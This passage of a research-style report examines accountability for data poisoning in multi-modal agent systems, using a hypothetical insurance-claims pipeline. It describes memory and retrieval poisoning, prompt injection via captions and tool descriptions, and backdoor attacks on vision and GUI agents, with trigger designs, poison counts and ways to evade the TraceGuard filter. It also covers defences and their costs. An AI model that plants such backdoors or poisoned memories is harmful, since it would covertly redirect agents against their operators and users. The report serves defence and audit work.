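# Accountability for data poisoning in multi-modal agent systems

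## How data reaches a multi-modal agent, and what accountability requires

A multi-modal agent system consists of one or more AI models that take in several kinds of data, such as text, images and audio, use software tools, and pass results to each other. Much of its data comes from outside, including customers' photographs, web pages, sensor readings and suppliers' documents. Data poisoning means planting or altering data that the system will learn from, retrieve or remember, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants.

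*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility where it did not. Poisoned data makes this difficult because the harm can occur long after the data enters the system. For example, someone might upload a poisoned file in January that leads an agent to pay out money in July, when the records would show an ordinary payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through agent systems, argues that a correct final answer is no longer enough to justify trusting a system that retrieves information, keeps memories and delegates tasks. People also need to see where the answer came from and where any unsafe influence entered.

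### One photograph in a claims system

A hypothetical insurer handles car claims with four agents. A vision agent reads damage photographs, and a retrieval agent looks up policy documents and past cases. A notes agent keeps a memory between sessions. An approval agent decides on payment and calls the payment tool.

A claimant uploads a photograph of a dented door with the caption "hail damage, quote from Northside Garage attached". The vision agent's encoder turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item. Items with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how alignment maps images and text into one shared embedding space, and how fusion combines the aligned representations so that the model can reason over both. Because pictures and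 text share a space, the retrieval agent can use the photograph as a search query. It fetches the items with the nearest embeddings, say three past hail claims and the policy's hail clause, and adds them to what the approval agent will read. Fetching items at the time of a question to help answer it is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The approval agent reads the vision agent's description of the damage, the retrieved items and any earlier notes, and pays €2,400. The notes agent then writes "Northside Garage, hail repairs: quote accepted", and the insurer files the photograph and the decision among its past cases. A year later, the insurer may use the same photograph to fine-tune its vision model, that is, to train it further for the insurer's own work. The same file would then have been a live input, a retrieved case, the source of a memory note and a training example.

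Outside data enters at seven places.

| Entry point | In the claims system | Who can supply the data | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Web images and captions behind the bought-in vision model | Anyone who publishes where the model's developer collects | From the model's first use |
| Fine-tuning set | Past photographs with assessors' verdicts | Claimants, garages, labelling contractors | After the next fine-tuning |
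| Retrieval collection | Policy documents and past cases | Claimants, garages, document suppliers | When a similar claim arrives |
| Agent memory | Notes on garages, claimants and procedures | Anyone whose material an agent reads during a task | In later sessions |
| Live input | Today's photograph, caption and quote | The claimant | At once |
| Tool description | The text that explains a parts-price tool to the agent | The tool's supplier | When the agent chooses among tools |
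| Message from another agent | The vision agent's damage description | That agent, and whoever influenced it | At once, and later if an agent saves it |

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software, but the model reads them as text from the tool's supplier. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to tools and data stores. *Trojan Horse* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested tool poisoning on 45 real MCP servers.

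Messages between agents pose a different problem. In the claims system, the approval agent may see only the vision agent's description of the picture, not the picture itself. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe how one agent can accept another's extraction error as fact. In their example, the first agent takes the wrong user number from a conversation, and the second uses it to fetch the wrong person's accounts. Their catalogue of 193 threats began as a list drafted with generative AI and checked by an expert, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), on agents in healthcare, adds that poisoned memory can spread from one agent to another, which cannot happen in a single-agent system.

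There is little good evidence that one kind of data can serve as a reliable check on another, such as a caption on a picture. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) concludes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that overlapping information across modalities does not necessarily make a model more robust when an attacker alters only one of them. Li and colleagues likewise find that corrupting a subset of the modalities can be enough. They also describe backdoors (behaviour learned from poisoned training data that appears only when a trigger is present) whose trigger is split between the image and the text. Each half is harmless alone, so an inspector who checks pictures and captions separately would pass both.

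### Poisoning and prompt injection

Prompt injection places instructions in a model's current input, and it works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST distinguishes data poisoning from indirect prompt injection by what the attacker controls. Data poisoning requires control of part of the training data, while indirect prompt injection requires control of a resource, such as a document or web page, that the model takes in at run time. For example, adding photographs of past cases with false verdicts to an approval agent's fine-tuning set is data poisoning, while putting an instruction to pay in a caption the agent reads is prompt injection.

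The poisoning of retrieval collections and memory falls between these definitions, and sources classify it differently. NIST classifies the poisoning of a RAG collection as indirect prompt injection, and *SEAL* (2026) does the same for the poisoning of agent memory. The security project OWASP lists prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses separately in its 2026 risks for language-model applications (SC Media, *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). Its list for agents has a separate entry for memory and context poisoning (FINOS, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*).

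For accountability, it is useful to distinguish attacks by whether the malicious data persists across sessions, so the definition of poisoning at the start of this report includes retrieval and memory. After a plain injection, the malicious text is among the inputs of the session that went wrong. Poisoned data entered earlier, in another session or before the model existed, so an investigator who reads only the failed session may find a plausible note and no sign of who put it there.

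Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that persistence also lets an attacker poison memory with one successful write, whereas an injection must be present every time it is to work. The planted text need not contain an instruction. For example, a document stating that Northside's quotes need no second inspection reads like ordinary office procedure. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defences against memory poisoning. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84.44% of attacks with tell-tale wording or structure but 42.50% of those without. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) also reports that defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning.

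A prompt injection becomes data poisoning when an agent saves the injected text to memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that misstates a user's preference and asks for outgoing invoices to go to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email is no longer in its context.

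### What attackers control

NIST lists four capabilities that attackers may have against generative models: control of training data, control of resources the model reads at run time, the ability to send queries, and control of the model's parameters. Attackers also differ in knowledge, from full access to the model's internals (white-box) to almost none (black-box).

Studies of agent memory usually assume an attacker with limited capabilities. Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who places content in web pages, documents or emails, but cannot read or edit the memory, cannot pose as the user and does not know which model is running. Yang and colleagues let the attacker append text to a single tool result, once. A dishonest claimant who controls a photograph, a caption and a quote fits this description well.

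Knowing about the memory system still helps an attacker. Yang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the planted text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and the results of trial runs. With the memory system Letta, the share of later tasks on which the agent carried out the attacker's aim rose from 15.30% to 46.26%.

Dash and colleagues assume that attackers have no privileged access and that users do not share memory. The claims system does have shared memory, so their rates do not carry over to it directly. Their assumptions also leave out the insurer's own staff. That is reasonable in a study of attacks by outsiders, but the staff matter once a garage is accused, because the insurer holds the records and has an interest in the result.

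### Four tasks

Accountability for poisoned data involves detecting the poison, limiting its effect, attributing the harm, and proving that attribution to someone who does not trust the operator. A system that does one of these well can still fail at another.

Detection may come after the poison has spread. If a filter flags the hail photograph in March, the note that an agent derived from it in January remains. Yang and colleagues tested the memory system A-MEM with the planted text in its original form and found that about 40% of the later sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one descendant of the original entry, so deleting only the original would have left copies in use. Limiting damage can also work without detection. For example, a ceiling on automatic payments caps the loss even if nobody notices the fraud.

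A system can stop a harmful action without identifying its cause. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a gate that inspects each tool call before it runs, blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Its records show which component made the call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. In the claims system, such a gate could stop the payment and trace the call to the approval agent, even though the fault lay in a note that another agent had taken from a caption. Some remedies also make attribution harder. For example, wiping the memory removes the evidence along with the poison.

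Even with logs, attribution is difficult. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems, on which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2%. These were general failures, with no attacker trying to mislead the investigator. Nian and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to traces, which record what each step did but not what it relied on. One way to fill this gap is a counterfactual test, in which investigators remove or replace the suspected cause, run the system again and compare the outcomes.

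Suppose the insurer deletes the note about Northside and reruns the July claim, and the approval agent refuses payment. That result may satisfy the insurer's engineers, but the garage has no reason to accept it, because the insurer chose the test, ran it and kept the logs. *Right to History* (2026) therefore treats knowing what happened and proving it to third parties as separate problems.

Nian and colleagues set five conditions for an audit that others can rely on. The record must show what the system did and in what context, allow a decision on whether a given rule was broken, link the action to those responsible, and be trustworthy itself. A record can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others. For example, a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct it. Digital signatures let an outsider check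 that the recorded entries are unaltered (integrity) without relying on the operator's system, but they don't show that the log holds every relevant event (completeness). Nian and colleagues leave open how to tell a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted, so it depends on how success is defined. Dash and colleagues count a success when the malicious instruction reaches memory, and measure separately how often a stored instruction affects a later session. For the agent system Hermes, the average rates were 66.67% for reaching memory and 64.70% for affecting a later session. For another system, OpenClaw, they were 34.25% and 17.40%. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate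 of about 43% on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw, well below either rate alone. Both systems ran on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B.

Yang and colleagues use the same term for success in the session where the text first arrives, which was 25.27% in their A-MEM runs with the original text. The text entered memory in 98.92% of runs, came back in 89.84% of later sessions and achieved the attacker's aim in 21.02% of them. The measured rate also depends on whether tasks or runs are counted. In a test where memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the system Memora let the attack through on 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of runs contained at least one such task.

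Detectors need two figures at the least. Recall, *r*, is the share of poisoned items that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. An investigator with a flagged photograph on the desk wants to know something else, namely precision: the share of flagged items that really are poisoned. This depends also on *p*, the share of all items that are poisoned. Out of *N* items the detector rightly flags *prN* and wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*fN*, so

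precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

By Bayes' rule, a detector's precision, the share of flagged items that are actually poisoned, depends on how common poisoning is. In tests by Dash and colleagues, PromptArmor had a recall of 67.67% and a false-positive rate of 1.00%. At those rates, its precision would be 98.5% if half of all items were poisoned, 41% if one in a hundred were, and 6.3% if one in a thousand were. In a set of 100,000 photographs, 100 of them poisoned, it would catch about 68 of the poisoned ones and wrongly flag 999 clean ones.

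When one item in a thousand is poisoned, better recall would hardly improve a detector's precision. The Aegis gate had a false-positive rate of 1.2% on 500 harmless calls. Even with perfect recall, a detector with that rate would have a precision of only 7.7%. Cutting PromptArmor's false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise its precision from 6.3% to 40%. The operator seldom knows *p*, the share of items that are poisoned, and an attacker who needs only a few planted items can keep it very low.

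## Poisoned training data and how it is found

An attacker can keep the share of poisoned items very low because a model can learn a false association from a few examples. Models that handle both images and text often learn from image-text pairs by contrastive training, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP. Each training step moves an image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. Suppose someone publishes a few hundred photographs of doors dented by shopping trolleys, all captioned "hail damage", and the developer of the insurer's vision model collects them. Each of these pairs trains the model to associate trolley dents with hail damage, and the millions of pairs about unrelated subjects do little to correct the error.

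Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, express this reinforcement as a formula. Each example changes the model through a gradient, *g*. For a single layer, the overlap between the gradients of examples *i* and *j* is the product of two similarities:

⟨*g*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ⟩ = ⟨*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ⟩ × ⟨*δ*ᵢ, *δ*ⱼ⟩.

Here *h* is the example's representation as it enters the layer, and *δ* is the direction in which the example pushes the layer's output. Clean examples on unrelated subjects push in many directions, so their effects spread out or cancel. Poisoned examples are built for one purpose, so their values of *δ* line up, and if their representations are also alike, the gradients add up. The harm therefore comes from what many pairs have in common, which is why checking pairs one at a time can fail. The formula covers only one layer, and the wider analysis is a first-order approximation.

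In targeted poisoning, the false association applies directly to the images the attacker chose, such as photographs of trolley dents. A backdoor instead relies on a trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of the photograph. Poisoned pairs of images and captions can look plausible. Li, Xiao and colleagues tested a filter that scores how well each caption matches its image, and it caught none of the poisoned examples from Shadowcast, an attack that keeps every pair plausible.

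Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis published targeted and backdoor attacks on contrastive image-text training in 2022, and Li, Xiao and colleagues still use both as test cases. Carlini and another group of co-authors examined whether an outsider could get poisoned image-text pairs into a real training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, first released in 2023, they concluded that an attacker could feasibly alter the public web pages from which developers collect data.

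### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Earlier studies of language models usually measured poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so poisoning a fixed share takes more planted documents, which suggested that size gave some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners.

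"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment in which researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. To separate the effect of the amount of clean data from that of model size, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They used three random seeds for each setting and trained 72 models in all.

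The attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not make the attack less effective. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. At the older benchmark of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

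Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many the model had seen. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The rate depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but they drew no general rule because they had only three mixtures to compare.

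All of these experiments used text and tested simple behaviours, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. They do not show that 250 image-text pairs would be enough to mislead a vision model. If the number of poisoned pairs needed stays roughly constant, they make up a smaller share of the data as training sets grow, which lowers a filter's precision unless its false-positive rate also falls.

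### Backdoors in agents that operate screens

Some agents look at screenshots and then click, type or scroll. If the insurer's approval agent used its payment software this way, a backdoor could make it press the wrong button.

*VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks the step that turns an instruction such as "click Decline" into a position on the screen. Each poisoned example is a screenshot with a 20-by-20-pixel patch of noise added and the patch's position given as the right answer. The model learns to click the patch regardless of the instruction. With 10% of the training examples poisoned, two sizes of the model Qwen2-VL clicked the patch in 94.1% and 94.8% of tests on average. On screens without the patch, their accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the unpoisoned models'. With 5% of the examples poisoned, the attack still succeeded in nearly 90% of tests when it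 targeted only the model's vision component.

The backdoor also survived further training. After Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the fully poisoned models on clean agent tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 72.5% to 98.4%, depending on the model and task. In one shopping task, a trigger on the "Accept All" button led the agent to accept cookies that it would otherwise have ignored.

The attack also worked in a divided design, in which GPT-4o planned each action and the poisoned model located its target on the screen. It succeeded in 82.2% and 87.5% of web tests for the two model sizes, but in only 39.0% and 41.6% of desktop tests, perhaps because the desktop screenshots had a much higher resolution. In this design, the planner's log would contain the correct instruction, such as "click Decline", even when the click landed elsewhere. An investigator would need the screenshot and the click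 coordinates to see what went wrong.

*Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called AgentGhost that is triggered only when two conditions are met together. The user's request must contain a certain phrase, such as "Change the setting", and the task must reach a certain state, such as one in which the agent has already taken a particular action. The agent then takes one extra harmful action, for example leaking private data through a background tool, and finishes the user's task as normal. A user who checks only whether the task succeeded would not notice the attack.

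AgentGhost succeeded in at least 99.7% of tests on every benchmark. The reported loss in normal performance was about 1%, although on the harder version of one benchmark the share of correct action types fell from 86.0% to 82.9%. The attack was much weaker when 0.1% or 1% of the training data was poisoned, and its success rate passed 90% only when more than 5% was poisoned. These percentages are shares of one dataset, so they do not show whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as it did for text.

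*AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack whose triggers are ordinary app icons in phone notifications. An attacker who knows the victim's phone number can choose when the agent misbehaves by sending a message through the right app. Each icon causes a different action. For example, a TikTok notification makes the agent declare its task complete, while a Facebook notification sends it to the home screen.

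The icons are small and look alike, so simple poisoning gave average success rates of only 36.6% to 82.4% across four agents. Luo and colleagues therefore trained each model first to tell the icons apart, then to link each icon to an action. With 5,000 poisoned examples per icon, average success over three icons rose to between 90.2% and 95.9%. About 2,000 examples per icon were enough to reach 90%. They tested the agents on recorded tasks, so success on live phones could differ.

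These three attacks require different levels of access. VisualTrap only requires adding examples to a training set, which a dishonest data supplier might be able to do. AgentGhost and AgentRAE also require control over how the model is trained, so they better fit a dishonest model supplier. If an insurer found a backdoor of this second kind, checking who contributed photographs to its own fine-tuning set could lead it to blame the wrong party.

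### How TraceGuard selects suspicious pairs

Li, Xiao and colleagues propose TraceGuard, a filter that runs before training. It uses the image-text pairs and two public encoders (CLIP's by default), and requires no access to the model being trained or information about the attack or the share of poisoned data. Because poisoned pairs have to reinforce one another, TraceGuard looks for unusual relationships between pairs instead of judging each pair separately.

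Its basic measure is called Neighbor Support. For each image *i*, the filter finds the *k* most similar images, with *k* set to 10, and compares their captions with the caption of *i*:

*S*(*i*) = (1/*k*) Σ *t*ᵢ · *t*ⱼ.

The sum runs over the *k* neighbouring images *j*, and *t* is the embedding of a caption. The product *t*ᵢ · *t*ⱼ is larger when two captions are more alike. A trolley dent captioned "hail damage" would have a low score if most of the photographs similar to it had captions such as "parking dent". A second score swaps the roles of images and captions to measure how similar the images are when their captions are close. TraceGuard computes six features in all.

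| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious value |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor Support, image to text | Whether similar images have similar captions | Low |
| Neighbor Support, text to image | Whether similar captions have similar images | Low |
| Neighbor Disagreement | Whether going to image neighbours and then text neighbours leads to different examples than the reverse order | High |
| Image-Text Support Gap | How much closer an example is to its neighbours in one kind of data than in the other | High |
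| Text-Span Frequency | How common the most repeated phrase in its text is across the corpus | High |
| Text-Span Erasure Gain | How much better the text fits those of similar images after the filter deletes one phrase | High |

No single feature works against every attack. In a test that allowed 5% false positives, Neighbor Disagreement caught 90% of the poisoned examples from the Shadowcast attack but only 9% of those from the Text-Guided Backdoor attack. Text-Span Frequency caught all of the Text-Guided Backdoor examples but only 2% of Shadowcast's.

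TraceGuard therefore converts each feature to a percentile and builds five rankings. The first uses the geometric mean of the two Neighbor Support scores, and the second uses Neighbor Disagreement alone. The third uses the higher of the percentiles for Text-Span Erasure Gain and Text-Span Frequency, and the fourth does the same with Text-Span Erasure Gain and the Image-Text Support Gap. The fifth uses an example's highest percentile on any of the six features.

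Each example then gets an agreement count, *a*, which is how many of the five rankings place it in their top 10%. The count is not a probability of poisoning, because the rankings share features and often agree for that reason alone. TraceGuard normally orders the corpus by the ranking whose top examples have the highest agreement counts.

It then has to decide how much of that ranking to remove. It tries fractions *q* from 1% to 70% of the corpus and calculates a contrast, *c*, for each: the average agreement count inside the selected group minus the average outside it. Among fractions with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one with the highest value of

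*q* × (*c* − 2).

Suppose the contrast is 3.0 for the top 5%, 2.8 for the top 10% and 2.2 for the top 20%. The scores are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.04, so TraceGuard selects the top 10%. So the removal threshold depends on the corpus.

Finally, TraceGuard checks whether another group fits better. If a phrase appears in much of the selected group but is rare elsewhere, TraceGuard gathers every pair that contains it. If several rare phrases together cover enough of the group, it can use them all. If it finds no such phrases, it looks for a sharp drop in feature values near the top of a ranking and considers only the examples above the drop. It removes the alternative group with the highest contrast, or the original selection if no alternative qualifies. On an attack called MP-Nav, the refinement and final selection raised recall from 5.0% to 100% and cut the share of clean examples removed from 20.1%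 to 4.4%.

### What TraceGuard catches, misses and costs

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The filter with the next-highest recall removed 46.9% and 23.0%, respectively. When Li, Xiao and colleagues trained models on the filtered data, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17.

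Finding most of the poisoned examples did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard found 91.3% of those from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, yet the attack success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control experiment, removing only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had found left the rate at 79.0%, while removing all of them cut it to 1.6%. The few that TraceGuard missed were enough for the attack to keep working, which fits with the finding on text that success depends on how many poisoned examples a model is trained on.

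At its average rates, TraceGuard's filter would also remove a large amount of clean data. In a corpus of one million pairs, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are poisoned, it would remove about 984 poisoned pairs and 53,946 clean ones. Only about 1.8% of the removed pairs would be poisoned, so a reviewer would have to check about 56 of them to find one. A developer with plenty of data might accept this loss, but a supplier accused because its photographs were among the removed pairs would have good reason to object.

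Even this example may be optimistic, because TraceGuard can fail when poison is rare. Li, Xiao and colleagues varied the poison rate of an attack called BadCLIP++. At each of the four rates they tested between zero and 5%, the filter removed 10% of the corpus but found none of the poison. In their main test it had caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison, although the reported removal figures imply a poison rate of only about 0.3%. Detection therefore seems to depend on the mix of data as well as the amount of poison.

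An attacker who knows how TraceGuard works can sometimes avoid it. Changing both the images and the wording in the BadCLIP++ attack reduced TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without any filter from 87.4% to 8.1%. Using two alternative wordings in the Text-Guided Backdoor attack reduced recall to 12.7% without lowering the attack's average strength before filtering. After filtering, the altered attack succeeded 16.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the original, though results for the altered version varied widely between training runs.

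The filter also removes data when there is no poison. It removed 5% to 10% of clean corpora from a single source, and 20% of a clean mixture of four equally sized sources. Within that mixture, it removed 41.4% of the examples from one source and 5.7% from another. Honest suppliers often repeat phrases or use unusual photographs. If Northside Garage gave every hail photograph the same caption, the repetition could look like a shared attack pattern.

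### Dormant poisoning and the Lookahead defence

Filtering the insurer's photographs cannot remove poison already in the model it bought. In dormant poisoning, an attacker alters a model so that it behaves safely at release but becomes harmful after someone fine-tunes it on harmless data. Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, adapt an earlier attack on text models to agents. The attacker simulates the fine-tuning that a later user might do, and adjusts the model to take safe actions before this simulated training and harmful actions after it. The later input doesn't need to contain a trigger, because the fine-tuning itself activates the behaviour.

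Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful actions on tests of the implanted behaviours from 1.0% to 98.7% in the language agent Qwen3-4B, and from 9.6% to 87.9% in the multi-modal agent Qwen3-VL-8B. Each model carried several harmful behaviours, such as fraud and disinformation in the language agents, and the same fine-tuning activated all of them. It also raised the rate of harmful actions by a smaller multi-modal agent from 36% to 79% on a test of kinds of risk that the attacker had not trained for.

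This could badly mislead an investigation. If the insurer fine-tuned such a model on clean photographs, its tests would show safe behaviour before fine-tuning and harmful behaviour after. The photographs would appear to be poisoned, and a filter that wrongly flagged some of them would seem to confirm it.

The Lookahead defence uses the released model's own safe responses as a guide. An attacker has to make the model respond safely at release for it to pass inspection, so Lee and colleagues record those responses before fine-tuning begins. This record, called the safety buffer, holds 50 examples, each with a harmful input, the model's response to it, and a harmless version of that input. For example, the harmful input might ask the agent to install software from an untrusted link, and the harmless version might ask it to open the official download page.

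Before each fine-tuning step, the defence makes a temporary copy of the model that has taken approximately that step. It then checks how likely the recorded response has become on both versions of the input. The copy should not be less likely than the released model to refuse the untrusted link, or more likely to refuse the official page. The training objective becomes

task loss + *μ* × average of [max(0, Δ) + max(0, Δ′)].

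Here Δ measures how much less likely the recorded response has become on the harmful input, and Δ′ measures how much more likely it has become on the harmless one. Both compare the temporary copy with the released model, and *μ* sets the strength of the penalty. If neither change goes in the wrong direction, the penalty is zero and normal fine-tuning continues.

After ordinary fine-tuning, each agent's rate of harmful actions, averaged over two benchmarks, reached as much as 93.9%. With Lookahead, the highest average was 14.2%, and the agents' performance on normal tasks was either better than after ordinary fine-tuning or within about one percentage point of it. When Lee and colleagues mixed the safety examples into a text model's training data without previewing each step, the model also stopped giving harmful answers, but it refused 44.0% of harmless test requests, compared with 2.0% under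 Lookahead.

Lookahead's main assumption is that the released model still has some safe behaviour to preserve, though the model doesn't have to be completely safe. In text models that two other attacks had already made harmful by the time of release, Lookahead reduced attack success from as much as 74.5% to at most 12.0%. If a model rarely refused harmful requests, Lookahead prompted it to write refusals for the buffer. The user also needs control over the fine-tuning and a set of harmful inputs, which Lee and colleagues took from public safety benchmarks.

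Using the released model as the reference can also preserve its faults. On one benchmark, the agent Granite-4.2-8B took harmful actions in 26% of cases before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 83%. Fine-tuning with the Lookahead defence kept it at 26%, so the agent was no safer than the version the user received.

### What access each defence needs

The older defences differ mainly in what the defender must be able to see or change. Activation clustering looks for groups in a trained model's internal activations, on the expectation that poisoned examples will form their own group. Spectral methods look for directions in the model's representations along which a poisoned group stands out. Both require access to the training examples and the model's internal representations. Repair by fine-tuning instead trains a suspect model further, usually on clean data, to weaken the false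 association. Li, Zhao and colleagues note in their survey that defences applied after training generally need full access to the model and a small clean dataset.

| Defence | Training examples | Model internals | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering and spectral methods | Yes | Yes, to read | A model trained on suitable data |
| TraceGuard | Yes | No | Public image and text encoders |
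| Repair by fine-tuning | Not the original set | Yes, to change | Clean data |
| Lookahead | Only the new fine-tuning set | Yes, to change | Harmful inputs and some safe behaviour at release |

An insurer that downloads a vision model can usually repair it or use Lookahead, but it can't filter the original training data unless the developer shares it. An insurer that only sends questions to a supplier's model can't repair the model or use Lookahead, so it must rely on the supplier or on checks of the model's inputs and actions.

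Attempts to repair poisoned models have had mixed results. In the TraceGuard tests, the repair method CleanCLIP cut one attack's success rate by 91.8 percentage points but BadCLIP++'s by only 4.0. Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data hardly weakened VisualTrap when the backdoor was in the vision component, even with half as much data as the original training used. Cheng and colleagues reduced AgentGhost's success rate from 100% to 80.6% with clean fine-tuning. Their own defence, which has the agent reflect on its actions, reduced exact harmful actions to 22.1%, but the agent still chose the harmful type of action 87.5% of the time.

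Changing the training process can work when filtering fails. RoCLIP, one such method, cut the success rate of the ToxicTextCLIP attack by 92.9 percentage points, while TraceGuard did not reduce it. But RoCLIP also lowered the model's performance on normal tasks by 17.8 points, so a developer would have to decide whether the protection was worth the loss.

### What a filter leaves for a later investigator

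TraceGuard's procedure ends by excluding the selected examples from training. A developer who then deletes them destroys much of the evidence about who supplied the poison. In the million-pair example, deletion would remove the 984 poisoned pairs that might have revealed the pattern and leave about 16, unmarked, among 945,000 others.

A developer could avoid this by keeping the removed pairs in a separate store, along with their sources, feature values and any shared phrase that led to their removal. An investigator who found one suspicious photograph could then look for others like it. The store would also let the investigator run a counterfactual test by training one model with a supplier's pairs and another without them. Training twice is expensive, which is one reason researchers have developed other ways to trace a harm to training examples.

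The investigator would also need the exact encoders and settings. TraceGuard found all of the MP-Nav poison with its default encoders, but none with three of the four alternatives that Li, Xiao and colleagues tried. An auditor who repeated the filtering with a different encoder could wrongly conclude that the developer had invented the original result.

Even a complete record of removals would not show that a supplier had acted dishonestly. In the clean mixture, the source that lost 41.4% of its examples had done nothing wrong. Li, Xiao and colleagues warn against treating removal as proof of malicious intent. An investigator can use high removal rates to decide where to look, but needs evidence that a supplier's examples caused the harm to make a case against it.

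Repair changes the model that contained the backdoor, so an investigator without a copy of the earlier version may be unable to reproduce the harmful output. Lookahead could leave a useful record if the developer kept the released model, the safety buffer and a log of the penalised steps. For a dormant attack, however, that log would point to the insurer's own harmless photographs, because they activate the behaviour that the model's supplier hid.

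## Poisoned images and documents in retrieval collections

An attacker with no influence over a model's training can still change its answers by planting an item in a collection the model searches. In the claims system, a garage could do this by submitting a photograph that the insurer later files among its past cases.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, set out two conditions that such an attack must meet. The retrieval condition is that the planted item *P* matches the question *Q* better than the clean items do:

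sim(*Q*, *P*) > sim(*Q*, *D*ᵢ) for every clean item *D*ᵢ.

Here sim is the similarity between two embeddings. The condition is stricter than necessary when the system retrieves several items, because the planted one only has to be among them. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer, *A*, when it reads the planted item:

model(*Q*, *P*) = *A*.

Some attackers will accept any wrong answer. Either way, a defence works if it stops the system from meeting one of the two conditions.

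### How a system finds an image

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, describe two common designs for matching a text question *q* to an image *I*. In caption-based retrieval, a model writes a caption *c* for each image, and the system compares the question with the caption:

*S*(*q*, *I*) = sim(*E*ₜ(*q*), *E*ₜ(*c*)).

In shared-embedding retrieval, the system compares the question with the image directly:

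*S*(*q*, *I*) = sim(*E*ₜ(*q*), *E*ᵥ(*I*)).

*E*ₜ is the text encoder and *E*ᵥ is the image encoder. When the system retrieves images by their captions, a detail that the caption omits does not affect retrieval, but the model that writes the answer may still detect it in the image.

### Planting an image with its text

In the Poisoned-MRAG experiments, each question consisted of an image and text, such as a photograph of a building and a request to name it. Liu, Yuan and colleagues planted five image-text pairs per question in a collection of 481,782 pairs. In the simpler version of the attack, they copied the question's image and attached false text. This required no access to the retriever and produced the attacker's answer in 98% of tests, averaged over eight models. The other version used a generated image that matched the false text, with small pixel changes to bring its embedding closer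 to the question's. It succeeded in 90% of tests but required full access to the retriever.

Both versions assume that the attacker knows the question in advance, including its image. A garage would rarely know which photograph a future claimant will upload.

Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested text-only questions in *MM-POISONRAG*, planting one false image with a matching caption for each question. The attacker's answer appeared in up to 46.4% of tests when the attacker had no access to any of the models, and in up to 56.8% when the attacker had access to the retriever. They also made a single irrelevant image that resembled every question. When the attacker had access to all the models in the system, this image reduced correct answers on one benchmark to below 1%, provided the same model reordered the search results and wrote the answers.

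### Why altering text alone failed in one study and worked in another

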